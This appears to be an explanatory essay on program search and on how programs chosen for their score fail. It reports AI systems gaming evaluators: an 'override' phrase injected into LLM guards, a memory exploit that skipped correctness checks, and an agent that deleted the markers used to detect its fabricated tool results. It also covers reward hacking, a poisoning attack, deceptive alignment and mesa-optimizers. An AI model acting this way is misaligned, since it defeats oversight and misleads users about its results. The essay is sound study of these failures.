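It does this by passing a number between 0 and 1, called a survey, from each condition to each of its variables. For the condition "*x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is true", the survey to *x* estimates the fraction of clusters in which the other conditions force both *y* and *z* to be false, so that *x* has to be true. Suppose *y* appears in only one other condition, which forces *y* to be false in half of the clusters, and the same is true of *z*. The survey to *x* is then ½ × ½ = ¼.

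If another condition requires *y* to be true in half of the clusters, there are four equally likely combinations of requirements on *y*. The algorithm discards the one that requires *y* to be both true and false. In one of the remaining three, *y* has to be false, so the survey to *x* becomes ⅓ × ½ = ⅙.

The algorithm starts with random surveys and recalculates them until they stop changing. It then finds the variable with the strongest overall tendency towards true or false and fixes it at that value. This satisfies some conditions and shortens others, and the algorithm recalculates the surveys for the smaller formula. Once all the surveys have dropped to zero, the rest of the formula is usually easy, and an ordinary local search can finish it. Survey propagation can solve million-variable random instances close to the threshold.

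The multiplication in these examples treats *y* and *z* as independent. This is nearly true in a large random formula, because apart from the condition they share, any chain of conditions linking them is usually long. Formulas that describe a computer chip, by contrast, contain many short loops, and survey propagation tends to do badly on them. So people who understand the method can predict where it will work or fail. But they have no proof that the surveys always converge or that no better algorithm exists.

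### Faster ways to search

Diffractor's complaint about slowness applies mainly to naive searches, which try programs at random or one after another. More intelligent searches use information about where good programs are likely to be. Programmers, for example, search for a program that works but consider only a few of the possibilities.

Training a neural network, the exception that Diffractor allowed, falls in between. The network's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, and a small change to a weight usually makes a small difference to the score. The training procedure can therefore calculate which small changes would improve the score, make them all at once, and repeat. This does not work for a Turing machine, because changing a single rule can completely change what the machine does.

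In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) analyse how much past experience can speed up a search. Experience helps by making useful programs shorter to describe, for example by letting them reuse parts of earlier solutions. Each bit of information about the solution in past data can at best halve the search time. Levin's search would need 40 million years to reach the 100-bit program, but only about a millisecond if past data supplied 60 of those bits.

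SATLUTION is a search of this kind for programs that solve satisfiability (SAT) problems, the general form of 3SAT in which conditions can have any length. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, describes how it uses language models to rewrite existing solvers. It began with five strong solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, an annual contest. In each cycle, one Claude model plans a change and another edits the code. The edited solver must compile and give correct answers on 115 easy formulas. It is then run on a larger set of problems, and separate programs check each solution it finds and each proof it gives that a formula has none. If it passes, it is timed on the 400 problems from the 2024 contest, which takes about an hour on 800 processors, and the results guide the next cycle.

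Yu and colleagues ran 70 cycles and then tested the best solvers on the 2025 contest's problems, which SATLUTION had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems within the time limit. The contest's first- and second-place solvers solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. Much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the five original solvers, which already contained decades of work on SAT. The search also needed written rules about correct solvers and sensible changes. In an earlier 20-cycle trial without these rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers.

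SATLUTION has no guarantee like Levin's. It considered only the changes that its language models proposed in 70 cycles, so it may have missed a much better solver. But a user can easily restore the guarantee by running a SATLUTION solver and Levin's search side by side, with half of the steps each. The combination takes at most about twice as long as the SATLUTION solver alone, and it has Levin's guarantee on satisfiable formulas with the constant factor doubled. In practice, the SATLUTION solver would produce essentially all of the answers, and Levin's search would only provide the guarantee. The same method works for any explicit solver, so moving beyond program search doesn't strictly require giving up asymptotic optimality. For the same reason, such an optimality proof is very little evidence that a solver is good.

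The solvers that SATLUTION produces are much easier to understand than a random Turing machine. They are written in C and C++, and every version comes with notes on what the models changed and its intended benefit. Yu and colleagues can name many of the techniques, such as exploiting symmetries in a formula or storing conditions more compactly. But the code grew by more than 10,000 lines, and its parts became so entangled that the researchers found it hard to measure the effect of any single change. A reader can therefore follow each step a solver takes without knowing which steps make it faster, or whether they would still help on a different kind of problem.

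## What can go wrong with a program chosen for its score?

Diffractor mentions three problems that a program found by search could have. It might fail on rare but important instances, have biases that someone can exploit, or be Goodharting, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track. The post gives each problem only a clause.

### Rare failures

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on 1 instance in 10,000. The chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A user needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. A user who skips them and runs the program on a million instances a day will get about 100 wrong answers a day.

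These figures apply only if the tests resemble the instances the program will be used on. If they don't, even a common failure can go unnoticed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and an evaluator scores the results. One task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an *n* by *n* grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked for a program that works for every *n* but scored the candidates only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but one of them gave inconsistent results when the researchers ran it on other values. Perfect squares make up only 0.1% of the first million whole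 numbers.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar gap in KernelBench, a set of tasks in which AI systems write kernels, or small programs for graphics processors. KernelBench tests each kernel on random numbers but doesn't adequately vary the shape of the data, its layout in memory or the hardware. It accepted an incorrect kernel whose parallel threads used one another's results without a necessary safeguard. Such faults often depend on timing, so a kernel may give the right answer on one machine and the wrong one on another.

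### Exploitable biases

A low average failure rate offers little protection when somebody else chooses the instances. Even if a program fails on only one instance in 10,000, anyone who knows that instance can submit it every time. For example, a spammer who discovers a phrase that a filter always lets through will put it in every message. The guarantee for the optimal polynomial-time estimator doesn't help here because it covers only the average error on questions that are likely to come up.

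An attacker can also try to create a bias during the search. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes such an attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose AI agents rewrite their own code and keep a record of their work on programming tasks. The attacker alters the tasks so that an agent writes insecure code while solving them. The agent uses its record to decide how to change itself next, so it may then build a tool that produces insecure code on similar tasks.

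AlphaEvolve's search can also exploit a bias. Georgiev and colleagues gave it a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models mishandled questions about what they would say if asked something else.

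Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the rules. The winning program told each guard that a system override was in effect and that it must now answer truthfully, and earned the full $110. The language models playing the guards were themselves the product of a search, because training selects a model's weights for a good score. AlphaEvolve's search had found an exploitable bias in them.

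### Goodharting

A program can score well by luck if the search tries enough candidates. A program that guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of passing all 20 tests in a set of yes/no questions. Among a million such programs, about one will have a perfect score, but its next answer will be right only half the time. If the search also tries one program that solves the problem, a user who picks at random among the programs with perfect scores has about an even chance of getting it.

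More tests soon fix this. With 40 tests, the chance that any of the million guessers passes them all is about one in a million. Doubling the number of candidates requires only one more test to keep that chance the same, so Kosoy's estimator can search so many programs with a manageable number of examples.

More tests of the same kind do not help if the measure itself has a loophole. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to find a ranking function, a formula whose value should fall as a geometric procedure makes progress. In the first few runs, some candidates used the number of objects the procedure had created so far. That number rises as the procedure runs, so a formula that subtracts it will keep falling whether or not the procedure makes progress.

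The gap between score and purpose can also grow as a search continues. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies AI agents that improve code using a visible score, and compares that score with results on separate tasks hidden from the agents. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the visible score improved but the hidden results did not. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures don't separate deliberate use of loopholes from code that fitted the visible tasks too closely, but either would mislead a user who trusted the visible score. Asking the agents to criticise their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench.

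### When a program's answers are checked

Levin's search checks every answer, so if a program fails on a rare 3SAT instance, the user loses time but doesn't get a false solution. Earlier lucky guesses don't help a program later, because the search checks each new answer separately.

When many answers are correct, the program's choice among them can still be biased. Suppose a railway uses a search to find a timetable that satisfies a list of conditions. Thousands of timetables may qualify, and the program may consistently pick ones that give a particular town the worst service. The conditions may also fail to express what passengers want. Goodharting is then possible even with a perfect checker, because a timetable can satisfy every condition and still be useless.

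The program must also have no access to the checker. Levin's search is usually described with abstract machines that can only output an answer. On a real computer, a program may be able to read or change the checker's memory, as happened in a well-known case in 2025.

### Two searches that cheated their evaluators

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system designed to translate code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors, and then to make the kernels faster. A language model proposed kernels, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that passed a correctness check and ran quickly. Sakana reported that some were 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch versions.

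Some of these gains were false. According to Import AI (2025), an AI research newsletter, a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had been cheating. Sakana then acknowledged that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). *Establishing Best Practices* explains one way to cheat on KernelBench. The benchmark runs a trusted kernel before the candidate, so the candidate may be able to reuse the trusted kernel's results instead of calculating its own.

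Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), found that the system's apparent speedups on 200 KernelBench tasks came largely from loopholes. Some kernels that exploited these loopholes appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. The researchers then built a stricter benchmark with more varied tests, and their system still found some kernels that beat PyTorch on it. The search could therefore produce real improvements, but nobody could tell from the original scores which ones were real.

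In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) expected cheating and took precautions. They wanted to stop a language model from pretending to use tools. When its input was very long, the model sometimes claimed to have run tests that it hadn't, and made up the results. The researchers had the Darwin Gödel Machine modify its own code for 150 rounds and scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this.

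To detect made-up tool use, the researchers added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool instead of using one. Agent 114 received a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing, although the model could still make up results.

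Zhang and colleagues had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detector's code from them. Hiding the code made cheating less common but didn't prevent it. The researchers could see what had happened from the code change that produced agent 114. The second-highest scorer, agent 96, had made real progress by removing false tool output from the text, and scored 1.67. A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded agent 96, even though it was the better agent.

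Evaluators with such weaknesses are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. They found that leading models given only the task description could cheat on 323 of the tasks, or 16%.

### Programs with goals of their own

Diffractor also mentions a danger in policy selection, where a weak logical inductor chooses a policy for a stronger one to use. The weak inductor might choose a policy that removes the weak inductor and locks itself in. The policy may have deserved its high score when it was chosen, but it does harm later, when a better policy is available and nothing is left to select it.

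The post doesn't use the term "inner alignment", which dates from the following year, but a reader can connect this danger with the question of whether a search might find a program with goals of its own. On 5 May 2018, six days after Diffractor's post, Paul Christiano discussed that question in *Are minimal circuits daemon-free?*

Christiano imagines someone searching for a program that has made good predictions in the past, then using it to predict the future. The search might find a daemon, a program that pursues some other goal and predicts well only because it has worked out that good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it might make predictions that serve its own goal and harm the user.

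Christiano suspected that this could not happen if the search always chose the smallest circuit that solves the problem. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, and its size is the number of gates. A daemon needs some of its gates to compute whether it should predict well. While it performs well, the answer is always yes. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions but cannot switch to predicting badly, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit.

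This argument is an intuition, not a proof. It assumes that the gates used for pursuing the goal can be separated from those used for prediction, but a daemon might use the same gates for both. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit for some tasks could be deceptive. If a task requires finding a program, even the smallest circuit may have to search for one, and that search may find a deceptive program.

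The argument also doesn't apply to every search that prefers short programs. A short program can run for a very long time, so it could do elaborate planning that a small circuit can't. Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs however slow they are. Levin's search is an intermediate case because it favours programs that are both short and fast.

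Later in 2018, Abram Demski, who had proposed policy selection, and Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, discussed the problem more generally in *Embedded Agency*. They point out that a real-world agent is made of parts, which may work against each other or against the agent as a whole. Designers may cause this deliberately by giving the parts different goals. It can also happen by accident when an agent searches a rich enough space for anything that works, because some of the things that work are themselves agents. In a common example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people have their own goals and use contraception.

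Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues introduced much of the current vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They call the original search the base optimizer. If it finds a program that itself searches for options that do well on some internal objective, that program is a mesa-optimizer. Outer alignment means giving the base optimizer an objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means making the mesa-optimizer's objective match the base optimizer's. By these definitions, a loophole in a scoring measure is an outer alignment failure, while a daemon is an inner alignment failure and can arise even if the measure is perfect.

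The most worrying case they describe is deceptive alignment, in which a program with a different objective performs well during training to avoid being changed. Thirty thousand random tests will usually catch a fault that occurs at random in 1 of every 10,000 instances, but they may never catch a program that misbehaves only when it can tell it is not being tested.

An experiment from 2025 links cheating on a score to wider misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals, and sabotage code for research on detecting such behaviour,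 none of which the training had rewarded.

The researchers had made cheating much easier to learn by describing it in advance. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The experiment shows that selecting a program for its score can change its behaviour on tasks the score didn't cover. It does not establish that the model was a mesa-optimizer, because it measured behaviour and did not identify an internal objective.

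### Would understanding the program help?

Alex Flint argues in *Search versus design* (2020) that people need to know how a complex artifact works before they can trust it. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a new aircraft based on test flights and a description of how each subsystem works. Flint also imagines a neural network that has learned to sort lists of numbers and passed every test. The tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, so Flint would not trust the network with people's lives before working out what each part of it does.

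Flint calls the alternative to search "design". Designers build something, then reorganise it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description, and repeat. A programmer might replace a hundred lines of code with a single function that "finds the lowest point of a curve", and can then use it without remembering the details. A search doesn't need these descriptions, because it only checks whether the whole program scores well. Most programs that work are hard to understand, so a search will usually find one of those.

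Users would find it difficult to make the search produce a true explanation along with the program. Flint discusses why in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, using Christiano's example of people who have machine learning but don't know Newton's laws. They can train a model to predict the positions of the planets, because they can check its predictions. If they also train it to explain the planets' motion, they can only reward explanations that sound plausible. In another case of Goodharting, the model may then learn to produce plausible explanations instead of true ones.

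In the discussion below that reply, Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but pointed out that search was producing far better AI. Another commenter, who was working on an AI architecture with a legible, hand-coded learning algorithm, wrote that the problems of alignment are "still really really hard" even with such an algorithm. The system may be easy to understand when it is switched on, but once it has read a book, it contains ideas that nobody put there. Levin's search is likewise legible, though the programs it finds may not be.

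The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is trying to define more exactly what it means to understand a trained program. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of a model as a way to estimate the model's average error by reasoning about how the model works. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes as a practical target that this estimate should be at least as accurate as one from running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computing.

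AlgZoo is a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), for testing this approach. One of the tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

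ARC has had more success with networks that have not been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random weights. Their method describes the possible inputs as a bell-shaped distribution, then calculates how each layer, through to the output, changes the distribution's average, its spread and some finer details of its shape. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of that from sampling with the same amount of computing.

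The advantage was greatest for rare events, where testing is weakest. A user needs tens of thousands of random tests to find a fault that affects 1 instance in 10,000, whereas a calculation about the whole distribution doesn't depend on the fault turning up in a test. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. But training destroys a regularity that random weights have, and extending the method to trained networks remains a major challenge. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs and of what counts as a failure, so a loophole in that description would carry over into the estimate.
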